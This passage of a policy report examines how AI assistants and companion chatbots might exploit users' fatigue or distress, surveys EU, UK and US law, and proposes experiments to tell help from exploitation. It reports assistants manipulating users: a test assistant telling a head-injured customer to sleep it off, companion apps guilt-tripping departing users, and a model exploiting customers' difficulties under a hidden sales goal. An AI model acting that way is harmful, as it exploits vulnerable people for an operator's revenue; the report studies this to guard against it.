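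Article 12's ban on personalised advertising is narrower still, covering only advertising to minors and advertising that uses especially sensitive data, such as health data. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment would also have banned personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities more generally, but Article 12 does not. Reordering a list for tired customers without changing the prices would probably fall under neither article.

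Before the proposal, the Centre for Information Policy Leadership (2026) warned that consumer rules based on categories such as age or health could overlap with existing data-protection and platform law and create uncertainty. That is a reasonable objection to another rule about health data, but a weaker one to a rule about tiredness inferred from spelling mistakes, which those categories may not cover.

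**AI agents.** Article 26 applies to software that can conclude contracts for a consumer. This includes a retailer's own shopping assistant, according to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by the law firm William Fry. On first use, customers would choose whether to confirm every contract, only some, or none. But if the provider is paid for proposing a contract or has a conflict of interest, the assistant would always have to disclose this and ask for confirmation.

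If the airline's assistant can buy the upgrade itself, it would probably need to disclose that the airline prefers that option. The proposal's recitals give a merchant's product preferences as an example of a conflict, although the rule seems better suited to an independent agent that takes commissions. The rule might not cover an assistant that only recommends the upgrade and leaves the traveller to buy it.

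Christoph Busch, a law professor at Osnabrück, considers the rules on agents especially important. According to Dolejš, the impact assessment cites Busch's work on the subject, and Busch says that the duty to inform should stop agents from becoming "double agents". That duty would help rested customers, but an exhausted one may confirm whatever appears, as the research on approval fatigue suggests. The disclosure also wouldn't necessarily reveal that the assistant had ranked the upgrade higher because the customer seemed tired.

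The proposal would also make clear that continuing to use a service counts as a commercial decision. A regulator could then argue that a companion app distorts such a decision when it responds to a goodbye by making the user feel guilty or asking a teasing question, even if the user buys nothing. The experiments by De Freitas and colleagues would be useful evidence.

For addictive features, including some AI interactions, the Commission mainly proposes letting users switch them off. It considered making "off" the default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it would disrupt businesses. Domínguez de Olazábal objects that the work falls on users, and fears a repeat of cookie banners. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Wie die EU Verbraucher im Internet schützen will*, makes the same comparison about one of the new rules, and notes that some restrictions would protect only minors. The objection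 is strongest for impaired users, since someone who can't keep their eyes open is unlikely to look for a setting.

The proposal would let the Commission itself fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover for certain infringements that span several countries. Under current law, authorities have mostly pursued tricks that they can see on a website. In May 2025, for example, EU consumer authorities told the fashion retailer Shein that practices including false discounts and false purchase deadlines broke EU law.

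### The AI Act's two bans

The EU's AI Act has banned two forms of manipulation since February 2025. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans are separate from the Act's rules on emotion recognition.

Cohen criticised an early draft for banning only subliminal techniques and the exploitation of groups defined by age or disability. The draft treated everyone else as if they weren't vulnerable, although machine learning can find one person's weaknesses, adjust to them, and repeat its attempts indefinitely. The adopted text covers manipulative and deceptive techniques in general, and protects individuals as well as groups. It also adds vulnerability due to "a specific social or economic situation", but still doesn't mention temporary states.

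Fatigue therefore doesn't fit well under the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities. The Commission's 2025 guidelines say that loneliness, which anyone may experience, is not a specific social or economic situation, and the same reasoning would exclude a missed night's sleep. A temporary economic problem such as heavy debt can qualify. The ban might therefore protect the customer who chose between a refund and a voucher, if "money is tight" meant serious debt, but not the exhausted traveller. The traveller would have a better case if the exhaustion came from a disability.

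The ban on manipulative techniques applies even if the customer has no particular vulnerability. A regulator would have to prove that the airline used a purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique, and that the technique appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision. It would also have to show that this led them to make a different decision, which caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to. Secretly reordering the list when a customer seems exhausted could be such a technique. The regulator needn't prove that the airline meant to harm anyone, though it's arguable whether a technique is "purposefully" manipulative if a program discovered it by itself.

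The harm requirement is the main obstacle. The Act's recitals refer to sufficiently important effects on health or financial interests, and include harm that builds up over time. One unwanted $180 upgrade would rarely be enough. The wording of this ban covers harm to a group of persons, so a regulator could try to add up the losses of thousands of tired customers, but the airline would certainly dispute that.

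The assistant that told an anxious customer with a head injury to sleep it off would be a much stronger case, because the possible harm is severe and the reply was meant to keep the customer from going to the emergency room. The customer was invented for a test, but a company that deployed such an assistant could fall under the ban on manipulation even though anxiety is temporary.

### The United Kingdom

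The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 fits the traveller's case better. Its consumer rules, in force since April 2025, list a person's circumstances as a source of vulnerability, alongside age, health and credulity. Unlike the EU proposal, they do not require those circumstances to be grave.

A regulator would have to show that stranded night passengers are particularly vulnerable to the practice and that the airline could reasonably have foreseen this. Foreseeability would be easy to show, because the airline records who has missed the last connection. The regulator would then have to prove that the screen was likely to change the average stranded passenger's decision, and that the airline had misled customers, used aggressive selling or fallen short of professional diligence. None of this depends on how well the software detects tiredness. UK financial firms have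 further duties to notice vulnerable customers, but airlines do not.

The Competition and Markets Authority can now decide such cases itself and fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. In November 2025 it opened its first investigations under these powers, into eight businesses including ticket sites, driving schools and online retailers. It suspected hidden fees, misleading time limits and extras that customers had to opt out of. The authority can document such practices by visiting a website, but this would not work for the airline's screen, because an investigator who writes calmly in the afternoon would see the ordinary eight-option list.

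### The United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the main US consumer regulator, but the FTC Act exempts airlines. The Department of Transportation polices unfair and deceptive practices by airlines, using tests very similar to the FTC's. Federal law also largely prevents states from applying their own consumer laws to airline prices and services, so travellers have fewer sources of protection than most shoppers.

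A hotel has no such exemption. Suppose the airline gives the traveller a voucher for a standard room, and the hotel's assistant infers that the traveller is exhausted and lists a $180 suite above the standard room. Consumer finance has a separate "abusive" standard, which could apply if an outside lender offered to let the traveller pay for the suite in instalments.

| Standard | What the regulator must prove | Applied to the hotel or lender |
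|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | A claim, omission or practice is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important | Strong if the assistant says "these are your options" and leaves out the free room; weak if the room is second |
| Unfair | Substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh | $180 each from many guests may be substantial, but the hotel will say that they could have tapped the second option |
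| Abusive (finance only) | The company interferes with the consumer's understanding of the terms, or takes unreasonable advantage of a lack of understanding, an inability to protect their own interests, or reasonable reliance on the company | Strong if the lender times its offer for guests who are too tired to compare its terms |

When a company targets a particular group, the FTC judges whether its claims are deceptive from the perspective of a reasonable member of that group. Its policy statement gives the example of terminally ill people, who may be especially susceptible to exaggerated claims of a cure. Exhausted guests could be such a group, but the hotel would violate the deception standard only if it misled them.

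Unfairness requires no false impression, so it fits the reordered list better than deception does. The dispute would be over whether guests could "reasonably avoid" buying the suite. A rested guest can easily decline a suite they don't want, so the FTC would need evidence that exhausted guests often can't. Refund requests the next morning would be better evidence of this than a higher sales rate.

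The "abusive" standard is the closest to exploitation because it includes taking unreasonable advantage of people who can't protect their own interests. It also doesn't require proof of substantial injury. But it applies only to consumer finance, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its 2023 policy statement on the standard in May 2025. The statute is still in force, and state attorneys general can also enforce it.

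US regulators have brought large cases over dark patterns. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. As in Europe, the FTC could base its case on a design that everyone saw, without showing that Amazon had targeted people whose judgement was impaired.

States are also applying existing bans on unfair and deceptive practices to AI, according to a law firm's analysis described in PYMNTS's *State AGs Expand AI Enforcement Using Traditional Consumer Protection Laws* (2026). One priority is AI marketed as a substitute for licensed professionals, and the analysis calls Pennsylvania's action against the chatbot company Character.AI a landmark. Such cases may protect distressed people who mistake a chatbot for a therapist, but they depend on what the product is presented as, not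 on how it treats a user it has identified as distressed.

### State laws on companion chatbots

New York and California have passed laws specifically on companion chatbots, which took effect in November 2025 and January 2026 respectively. Both require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to crisis services. New York also requires regular reminders that the user isn't talking to a human. California requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI when a reasonable person might be misled into thinking it's human, and has extra protections for minors.

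A regulator enforcing these duties needs to show that the procedure or notice was missing, which is far easier than proving manipulation. But the laws protect people mainly in an acute crisis. They don't specifically stop a companion app from answering an adult's sleepy goodbye with "I exist solely for you". They also exclude chatbots used only for customer service, so they wouldn't help the traveller even if federal law allowed them to.

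Utah's 2025 law on mental-health chatbots regulates selling more directly. It bars a company from using what a user types to decide whether to show an advertisement, which product to advertise or how to present it, except when the company is advertising the chatbot itself. A regulator has to prove only that the user's words influenced the advertisement, not that the user was impaired, that the company knew, or that anyone was harmed. A similar rule for airlines would forbid an assistant from promoting an upgrade because a message sounded exhausted. It might also stop the assistant from offering a paid hotel room to a traveller who says they need somewhere to sleep, unless it made an exception for customers' requests.

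## Limits on what may be done with a sensed state

Utah's law restricts how a company may use what a user types. Other rules govern whether a company may or must infer a person's state at all. EU law forbids an airline from using software that detects anger in its call-centre employees' voices. British rules require an online casino to look for signs that a customer is losing control.

### Rules against inferring a state

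Since February 2025, the AI Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical and safety reasons. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or typing rhythm. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban stops a call centre from tracking its employees' anger by voice, but not its customers'.

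The Act's recitals justify the ban partly by the imbalance of power at work and in education. A traveller is also in a weak position when only one airline has a free seat.

Outside work and education, the EU AI Act requires companies to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. The Act also classes these systems as high-risk, so their developers will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in automatic logging and make human oversight possible. A 2026 amendment postponed these high-risk duties to 2 December 2027. The duties don't specifically forbid a company to use the emotion it detects to sell things.

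The airline's assistant would probably fall outside all of these rules. It works from the wording of messages, which isn't biometric data, and it infers tiredness, which the recitals treat as a physical state rather than an emotion. An assistant that listened for distress in the traveller's voice would have to disclose this.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it give extra protection to health data. A company can use such data only with explicit consent or on one of a few other grounds. One late night probably reveals nothing about a person's health, but a companion app that records someone as exhausted and hopeless every night for a month probably holds health data.

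Data about ordinary tiredness still falls under the GDPR's general rules. A company that collects data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. If the airline says it analyses messages to simplify its replies, it will struggle to justify using the same analysis to rank offers. People can also object to the use of their data for direct marketing, including profiling, and the company must then stop, but they can't object to a use they don't know about.

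### Rules that require companies to notice

The Gambling Commission, which licenses betting and gaming companies in Great Britain, requires online operators to monitor customers for signs of harm, including spending, time spent gambling, patterns of play and what customers tell the operator. When an operator finds what its own procedures define as strong indicators of harm, it must stop marketing to that customer and block new bonus offers. Automated systems must act promptly, but the operator must review each case manually and let the customer contest the decision.

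In its 2021 guidance, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes a vulnerable customer as someone whose personal circumstances, such as poor health, a bereavement, low savings or weak financial skills, make them especially susceptible to harm. The regulator expects firms' staff to recognise signs of vulnerability and make it easy for customers to disclose their needs. Since 2023, firms have also had a duty to act in good faith, which rules out exploiting customers' emotions to create demand for a product.

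In December 2025, China's internet regulator proposed a more intrusive duty for AI services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft rules are aimed more at AI companions than at airline assistants. Providers would have to be able to recognise a user's state, assess their emotions and dependence on the service, and step in when they found extreme emotion or addiction. The draft would also bar providers from manipulating users into unreasonable decisions or obstructing those who want to leave.

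The two sets of rules mostly concern different evidence, which limits the conflict between them. The EU's emotion-recognition rules cover faces, voices and other biometric data, while a casino can learn much about a customer from its own deposit records. The conflict is greater for a companion app, which can hardly assess a user's emotions without analysing intimate conversations.

The gambling code is the most useful model for rules on sensed states because it limits selling once a casino identifies a customer in trouble. The casino then has to stop sending that customer bonuses.

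### A gambler who clicked "accept"

*RTM v Bonne Terre* tested whether a vulnerable person can validly agree to the use of their data. RTM, a problem gambler, used the betting site Sky Betting and Gaming from 2017 to about the start of 2019. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Gambling with Consent* (2025), he argued that the company had tracked him with cookies and sent him an average of two marketing emails a day without valid consent. He had clicked "accept and close" without reading the terms.

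In January 2025 the High Court ruled in his favour. The judge considered his actual state of mind, how autonomous his choice was, and what the company could prove. She found that his gambling problem had left him legally capable of deciding, but had impaired his autonomy so much that he had not consented freely enough.

The Court of Appeal overturned this decision on 21 April 2026. According to the official summary of *RTM v Bonne Terre Ltd* (2026), the test of consent is objective. A company has to show that the customer did something that signified agreement, such as ticking a box, and that this agreement was freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. It doesn't have to prove what the customer was thinking, and the customer's vulnerability is irrelevant. The court also held that profiling RTM for marketing was not necessarily unlawful, and sent the case back to the High Court.

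The company and the UK's data-protection regulator had both accepted that a gambling problem could matter if the company knew, or ought to have known, about it. The Court of Appeal rejected that position because the legal question is whether the customer gave consent, and in the court's view the company's state of mind is irrelevant to that question.

This is reasonable for a cookie banner, since a website usually can't tell who is desperate when they click. It is less reasonable when the company's own software has just classed the customer as exhausted. Under the ruling, a traveller who taps "personalise my offers" at 1 a.m. can give valid consent however tired they are, if the request is clear and they are free to refuse. SCL's *Court of Appeal clarifies consent standard in gambling advertising case* notes that capacity remains relevant, but ordinary tiredness rarely removes it.

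The law may change again. The UK Supreme Court gave RTM permission to appeal in part on 28 September 2026, in *Hestview Limited and another (Respondents) v RTM (Appellant)* (2026). The case summary lists three issues, including whether consent has a subjective element, but doesn't specify which of them the permission covers.

Customers have also had little success suing gambling companies for failing to notice their problems. In *Lee Paul Gibson v TSE Malta LP (t/a Betfair)*, a property owner who had lost over £1.4 million argued that Betfair knew or should have known about his gambling problem. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025), the Court of Appeal confirmed that operators owe gamblers no general duty of care, though they must still follow the regulator's rules.

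The High Court ruled similarly in November 2026, when it dismissed a claim by the family of Luke Ashton, who died in 2021. Andrews (2026), in *High Court gives important judgment on gambling operators’ duty of care*, summarises the ruling for the barristers' chambers that represented the winning side. An operator has a duty of care only if psychiatric injury is foreseeable, which would probably require it to be on notice of a diagnosed gambling disorder or of behaviour extreme enough to show a total lack of control. The judge stressed how hard it is to identify customers at risk, and held that breaking a regulatory duty doesn't by itself make an operator liable to its customers.

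A tired airline passenger would fall far short of that threshold. Regulators can act against a gambling company that ignores signs of harm, but that power doesn't protect customers in industries where companies have no duty to notice such signs. Those customers' protection depends largely on how the company designs its system.

### Keeping the estimate away from sales

A company can use its estimate of a customer's state to help them without also using it to sell to them. The Centre for Future Generations wants EU law to classify the use of mental-state data for persuasion, retention or pricing as an unfair commercial practice. It also suggests that emotion-based personalisation should be off by default for children.

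The airline could follow this principle by splitting its assistant in two. One component would choose and order the options using only the booking. The other would receive that list and the estimate of tiredness, and could shorten sentences or explain terms but not add, remove or reorder options.

The sales component has to be separated from the conversation as well as from the estimate of tiredness, because it can infer tiredness from the traveller's misspelt messages. The component that rewrites the text must not be rewarded for sales, or it may learn to describe the upgrade more attractively to tired people.

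A fixed order can also favour the airline. If every customer sees the upgrade first, showing tired customers only the top two options still gives the airline an advantage with them. Listing the free options first would avoid this.

The main drawback of barring an assistant from promoting paid products based on a sensed state is that some of those products would help the user. An airline's assistant, for example, could no longer move a paid hotel room up the list for an exhausted traveller. The airline could instead let customers ask for a room and then show all the rooms in order of price.

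### Holding back offers

The airline could go further and stop promoting paid extras while it classes a customer as impaired, as casinos must when they find strong signs of harm. Customers could still buy the upgrade if they asked for it.

False alarms make withholding the offer expensive. The detector in the earlier example flags 170 of every 1,000 sessions, and 90 of those involve people who aren't impaired. If 20% of these 90 would have bought the $180 upgrade, the airline could lose up to 18 sales, or $3,240, though some would ask for it anyway. The 20 impaired customers the detector misses would still see the offer.

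Operators lose money on each flag, so they have a reason to set a high threshold. They can do this under the British gambling code because they write their own definition of a strong indicator. An outsider therefore needs to check how many people the system flags and how many it should have flagged.

A hold prompted by fatigue should last until the traveller has had a chance to sleep. If the assistant lifted it as soon as the traveller sent one tidy sentence, it would protect them for only a few minutes.

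### Delays and easy reversal

A company can let customers decide again when they are rested, either by holding the offer until morning or by letting them cancel without a penalty. Neither option requires detecting impairment. If an airline lets everyone who buys after midnight cancel until noon, it doesn't have to label anyone as impaired, and nobody loses protection because a detector missed them.

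US rules already require airlines to hold a fare or allow free cancellation for 24 hours, but only for bookings made at least a week before departure, so the stranded traveller doesn't qualify. Such limits have a practical reason, since an airline that holds a seat overnight may be unable to sell it to anyone else.

Delay is useless if the flight leaves at 6 a.m., and a traveller can't return an upgrade after sitting in the seat. The airline could instead ask for one clear confirmation that shows the free alternative at the same size. Cancellation rights can also fail because people forget them or give up on a long form. A message the next morning with a one-tap refund would help with both problems.

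Reversal is much less useful for companion apps, because a refund can't restore two hours of lost sleep and a user can't take back a secret they disclosed while distressed.

### A mode without sensing

Wei and colleagues recommend that users be able to turn off physiological adaptation without losing the service. Turning it off should remove both the sensor data and the instructions to act on them. Their preliminary test supports removing both, because the instructions alone sometimes led the chatbot to adapt. The control should also be available throughout the conversation, not just on a consent screen at the start.

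They also recommend a constant indicator that the system has access to physiological data, with a clear sign when it uses the data to adapt a reply. The indicator should show how the data flows, not just an uncertain guess about the user's state. "Your heart rate is influencing this answer" states a fact, while "You seem anxious" may be wrong and could make the user anxious.

Users who choose the mode without sensing lose any help the adaptation provides. Exhausted people rarely look for settings, so it would be safer to leave sensing off by default and offer it when the user is calm, for example during device setup.

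Users can't switch off sensing in the same way in a text chat, because the assistant has to read their messages to answer them. The airline can delete an instruction to infer tiredness, but the model may still respond to signs of it. If it does, a setting labelled "no sensing" would be misleading.

### Logs and registers

An audit trail would make the other limits easier to check. Wei and colleagues suggest recording which physiological signals were available, when the model received them, and which adaptation instructions were active. For the airline, a useful log would also include the estimate of tiredness and the list of options on the screen. An auditor could then see whether the upgrade moved up the list whenever the estimate rose.

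The log would be sensitive, since it would show when thousands of people were exhausted or upset. The airline could store it under random session codes, keep it away from the marketing department and delete it once the time for complaints has passed. The airline also can't explain every response from a log. If a model learned from sales data to respond differently to short messages, there may be no estimate of the user's state or instruction to record.

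*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* suggests that platforms hosting AI assistants could require operators to register their commercial goals, so that auditors could look them up. This would help auditors trace a pushy reply to the operator, which they often can't do from the conversation alone.

Operators would object to revealing their sales strategies, but opening the register only to auditors would limit that exposure. Vague entries are a bigger weakness, because "help travellers find a comfortable journey" could mean "sell upgrades". To catch these, a platform could compare each entry with the operator's instructions, which it already stores. The register should also state what the system is rewarded for in training, because a system rewarded for sales may have no written goal.

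Jiang and colleagues also recommend using a lower threshold to flag replies to customers who disclose distress or money worries, or having a person review those replies, because the researchers' detectors miss more exploitation in these conversations. These measures mean more false alarms and more strangers reading about people's troubles.

### What AI companies promise

Several AI companies have published rules that overlap with these limits. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, lets operators restrict and adjust what Claude does but not turn it against users. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should not manipulate users against their own interests, for example through false urgency or by exploiting emotions, which comes close to a ban on exploiting an impaired state.

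OpenAI's Model Spec bars models from pursuing revenue or upselling for OpenAI as a goal in itself, but this doesn't prevent an airline from giving the model a sales goal. OpenAI's usage policies, like the EU ban, forbid customers to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

OpenAI said in January 2026 that ads in ChatGPT would not influence its answers and would not appear near sensitive topics such as mental health. Separating ads from answers resembles separating sales from help. But the ads can still match the subject of the conversation, so a person who writes at 1 a.m. that they are stranded might see one for a hotel. Anthropic said the following month that Claude would remain free of ads. That promise covers Anthropic's own product, not an airline's assistant built on its models.

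These documents set out how the models should behave, which can differ from how they actually behave. In the tests of hidden sales goals, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini exploited customers' difficulties.

### Objections to the limits

**Paternalism.** A tired adult may resent an assistant that hides offers for their own good. The judge in the Ashton case likewise emphasised personal autonomy. This is a strong objection to refusing a purchase, but a weaker one to holding back a promotion. A traveller who asks for the upgrade should get it at the normal price. Xu and colleagues say systems should keep alternatives visible, support the user's own reasoning, and never present a recommendation as the caring option. They also warn against treating agreement as authorisation, but a system that overruled a clear request because of this warning would itself be paternalistic.

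**Stigma.** A record that someone is "vulnerable" can follow them long after the situation that prompted it, such as a missed flight, has passed. Xu and colleagues propose that an assessment should expire with the situation and never become a lasting classification of the user. This works well for fatigue but less well for gambling, where the signs may emerge over weeks and an operator that deleted its assessments each night would miss them. Expiry is also hard to reconcile with keeping an audit log, so the log should be inaccessible to the systems that deal with customers.

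Errors may also be more common for some groups than for others. People writing in a second language could trigger the flag more often because of their spelling and get simplified answers they don't need. Letting users see and undo the changes would reduce the harm, but the company should still check which groups its system flags.

Strict limits may deprive people of help. Xu and colleagues cite documented cases in which companion chatbots eased suicidal thoughts. They argue that users who lose such support on a regulated service may move to less regulated ones instead of finding human help. The limits should therefore restrict selling and retention more tightly than assistance. A companion app can comfort a distressed user without using the distress to keep them from ending the conversation. This distinction is harder to maintain when the company earns money from every extra minute of use.

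A duty to notice impairment could give companies an excuse to monitor everyone constantly. They can avoid much of this monitoring by starting with information they already hold. The airline knows who missed the last connection, so it doesn't need to analyse anyone's typing to offer every stranded passenger a simpler screen and a chance to cancel. A casino can start with the bets and deposits it already has to record.

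A companion app may have no such substitute. Running the analysis on the user's phone and deleting the result would keep the company from collecting it, but software would still examine intimate conversations for signs of distress. Some users would accept that in exchange for help in a crisis and others would not, so anything beyond a narrow check for immediate danger is hard to justify without asking them first.

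## How to test whether an adaptation helps users or only raises sales

An auditor can use an airline's logs to check whether its estimate of a customer's tiredness affected the order of the offers. Testing whether the adapted screen helps tired customers requires an experiment. No trial has yet varied both people's real fatigue and a system's adaptation, so the evaluation below is a proposal, though most of its parts come from existing studies.

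### The design

Every participant faces the stranded traveller's decision, with the same flights, prices and eight options. The evaluator randomly assigns each person to decide while either rested or tired, and to see either the airline's ordinary long list or the short list it shows to customers it classes as tired. This creates four groups, or cells, which let the evaluator separate the effect of the list from the effect of being tired.

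The evaluator records four outcomes:

- comprehension: whether people can say, straight after choosing, what the upgrade costs, whether there was a free alternative and whether they can cancel;
- choice: which option they take, including closing the chat;
- sales: what the airline earns from that choice;
- the next-day choice: what they choose after a night's sleep, once they have seen all eight options and a correction of any false claims.

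The next-day choice is the closest practical substitute for the unimpaired choice. Everyone makes it, including people who bought nothing the night before. A buyer's first purchase counts as endorsed if they choose the upgrade again and as regretted if they don't.

Participants should have money at stake. In the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, people staked part of a bonus on an investment task after taking a quiz to check that they understood it. Giving 4,000 people $180 each would cost $720,000. It would be cheaper to carry out the choices of only one participant in ten, drawn at random afterwards.

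The evaluator should also publish the analysis plan before collecting data, including how large a rise in regretted purchases would count as failure. Otherwise the airline could report whichever outcome looked best.

### What the sales figures show

Suppose the evaluator tests 1,000 people per cell and gets the same sales rates as in the airline's constructed test: 20% from the long list and 18% from the short one among rested users, and 22% and 34% among tired users. The difference-in-differences is:

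(34 − 22) − (18 − 20) = 12 − (−2) = 14 percentage points

To find the margin of error, the evaluator calculates *p*(1 − *p*)/1,000 for each cell, where *p* is the cell's sales rate, then adds the four results and takes the square root. This gives a standard error of 2.65 points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a margin of error of 5.2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 9 to 19 points. With 250 people per cell, it would run from about 4 to 24.

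Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the 14 points. The short list affects tired people differently from rested ones. But that isn't evidence of exploitation, since reading glasses also make more difference to people with poor eyesight.

### Splitting the extra sales

The next-day choice shows what makes up the 12-point rise among tired users. The table gives two possible results, again with made-up figures. In both, 35% of tired users want the upgrade when they choose again the next day.

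| Per 100 tired users | Long list | Short list, case A | Short list, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought it and still want it (endorsed) | 18 | 20 | 31 |
| Bought it and no longer want it (regretted) | 4 | 14 | 3 |
| Didn't buy it but want it (missed) | 17 | 15 | 4 |
| Didn't buy it and don't want it | 61 | 51 | 62 |
| Total sales | 22 | 34 | 34 |

In case A, regretted purchases rise from 4 to 14, which accounts for 10 points of the 12-point increase in sales. The rise in endorsed purchases, from 18 to 20, could easily be chance. For every 1,000 tired customers, the airline takes an extra $18,000 for upgrades that buyers don't want the next day. If rested users show no similar rise in regret, the adaptation is exploiting tiredness.

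In case B, endorsed purchases rise from 18 to 31, and regretted ones fall from 4 to 3. The short list helps tired people get something they wanted, so it is an accommodation. The airline sells as many upgrades as in case A and earns the same extra $21,600 per 1,000 tired customers.

The evaluator also needs to count missed purchases, because an operator judged only on regret would do best by refusing to sell anything to tired users. That would cause no regretted purchases, but 35 of every 100 tired users would miss an upgrade they wanted. An assistant that never adapted would cause nearly as few regretted purchases as case B (4 against 3), but more users would miss an upgrade they wanted (17 against 4).

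Adding regretted and missed purchases gives the number of people who ended up with the wrong option, which is 21 for the long list, 29 in case A and 7 in case B. The two errors aren't equally serious. A regretted upgrade costs $180 if the airline won't refund it, while a missed one does little harm if the seat is still on sale in the morning. The evaluator should report the two errors separately and explain any weighting.

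### Swapping which option earns money

For a second check, the evaluator needs only a copy of the assistant and a set of customer messages. The evaluator changes which option earns the operator money and keeps everything that matters to the customer the same. In the normal version, the airline earns $180 from each upgrade and nothing from free rebooking. In the swapped version, the evaluator writes in the assistant's instructions that a partner pays the airline $180 for each free rebooking and that another company receives the whole upgrade fee.

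The customer still faces the same flights and prices, so a list designed to help tired customers should stay the same. Suppose instead that the evaluator finds this:

| Share of screens with the upgrade first | Upgrade earns money | Rebooking earns money | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer sounds tired | 90% | 15% | 75 points |
| Customer sounds rested | 50% | 40% | 10 points |

The order favours the airline's earnings in both groups, but much more when customers sound tired. The difference is 75 points for customers who sound tired and 10 points for the others, an excess of 65 points. If it were 10 points for both groups, the assistant would favour the airline without singling out tired customers.

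*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* is a partial precedent, but it tested only goals that conflicted with the model's own recommendation. Swapping the goal also covers cases where the two agree, so it can show whether an assistant gives good advice only when that advice serves the goal.

If an assistant learned from sales data, the developer would have to retrain a copy with the reward swapped, as well as change the instructions. The original may have learned to put the upgrade first regardless of its instructions, and a careless evaluator would take the unchanged order as evidence that revenue doesn't affect it. Even an order that stays the same after retraining can be bad for users, so the swap can't replace checking what they choose the next day.

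### Reading the results together

| Result among tired users | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| Sales depend on the user's state, but there is no next-day choice | The adaptation affects tired people differently; no verdict on help or exploitation |
| Sales rise through endorsed purchases, and the screen stays the same after the swap | Accommodation that also earns money |
| Sales rise through regretted purchases, with no such rise among rested users | Exploitation |
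| Regretted purchases rise equally among rested users | A dark pattern that harms everyone, whatever their state |
| Endorsed and regretted purchases both rise | Help for some and harm for others; try another version, such as free rebooking first |
| Sales fall, and so do both regretted and missed purchases | Accommodation that costs the airline money, so it may later drop it |
| Regretted purchases fall, but missed ones rise sharply | Overprotection |
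| Comprehension improves, but choices stay the same | A clearer screen, with no evidence of better decisions |
| Regret doesn't rise, but the order follows the money after the swap | No harm found yet, but users are protected only while their interests match the airline's |

### When the next-day answer misleads

People often justify what they have already bought. A traveller who spent $180 at 1 a.m. may defend the decision the next morning to avoid feeling foolish, which would make case A look like case B. Asking "are you happy with your purchase?" invites that defence. A better test is to refund the money, show all the options again and let people choose without reminding them what they chose the night before.

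The evaluator can check for this problem by comparing how many tired people want the upgrade the next day after each list. Because the evaluator assigned the lists at random, the two shares should be about the same. In the table they are, since endorsed and missed purchases add up to 35 in every column. If the total were 35% after the long list and 42% after the short one, the short list would probably have influenced the next-day answers too. The evaluator could then ask a separate group of rested people to choose in advance for a night like this one, since they would have no purchase to defend.

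People's needs also depend on their state. Someone who has been awake for 18 hours benefits more from a wide seat than someone who slept well. In case B, 31% of tired users buy the upgrade from the short list and still want it, while only 18% of rested users buy it from the same list. An evaluator who used rested users' purchases as the standard would wrongly conclude that the airline had oversold.

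When offering the next-day choice, the evaluator should therefore restate the facts of the night before, including how long the person had been awake and how long the flight would be. A rested person may still underestimate how bad the night felt. The evaluator can ask participants at the time to rate how much they need rest, and after the flight can again ask those who actually travelled. Nobody can return a seat by then, so the later answer is only a cross-check.

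Some people won't reply the next day. If a fifth of the 340 tired users who bought from the short list drop out, the evaluator can't classify 68 purchases, or nearly 7 of the 34 percentage points. Paying people to reply would help. The evaluator should also calculate the result twice, first counting all the missing buyers as satisfied and then as regretful.

### Testing tired people without harming them

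Keeping people awake all night to study how they shop is hard to justify. Akbulut and colleagues argue that causing real harm in an experiment is indefensible, so they measured small losses as a sign of larger ones. An internal Google DeepMind ethics board, chaired by independent academics, supervised their studies. At the end, participants received a video, a written explanation and a compulsory quiz about what had really happened. An airline's evaluator should also refund every regretted purchase and make sure that no participant drives home exhausted.

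The evaluator can avoid causing extra fatigue by randomly assigning the time of the test. Volunteers could take part at 2 p.m. or at 11 p.m. after a normal day, and night-shift workers before or after a shift. This would also produce evidence on ordinary late-evening tiredness, which the experiments on sleep loss barely cover. The effects would probably be smaller than after a sleepless night, so the test would need more people.

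Mental load is easier to create. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) randomly assigned 1,648 people to an easy or a demanding chat before a decision. In the demanding chat, a chatbot described four musicians through comparisons, such as the third earning half as much as the first and the fourth earning the same as the third. Participants then had to remember the fourth musician's details while making an unrelated choice. They reported much higher mental demand than those given the easy chat (d = 0.85 to 1.08).

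The load strengthened the effect of wording in two of three problems. In one of those two, a choice between a safe and a risky plan, the effect rose from small (0.21) to nearly large (0.73). In three other problems, the load didn't strengthen people's preference for the status quo. An evaluator who used this method might therefore find a danger in the airline's wording but miss one in a preselected default. Load is also not the same as fatigue, so a load test can't show that an assistant is safe for exhausted customers.

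The airline could instead test its real customers, some of whom are already tired. It would assign the screen at random but would have to rely on its detector to identify the tired customers. The detector in the earlier example flagged 80 impaired and 90 unimpaired people per 1,000 sessions. If the short list raises sales by 12 points among the impaired people and lowers them by 2 among the unimpaired, sales to flagged customers rise by less than 5 points on average. The airline's sales report would then understate the effect on tired people by more than half. Asking customers the next day how long they had been awake would help separate the two groups.

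### Simulated users may not tire like people

Many developers test assistants on language models that play the customer. This is cheap and doesn't require depriving anyone of sleep. But an instruction to "act exhausted" may change how a simulated user writes without changing the decisions it makes. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem with simulating ability. Models told to act like ten-year-old pupils greatly overestimated what such pupils can do.

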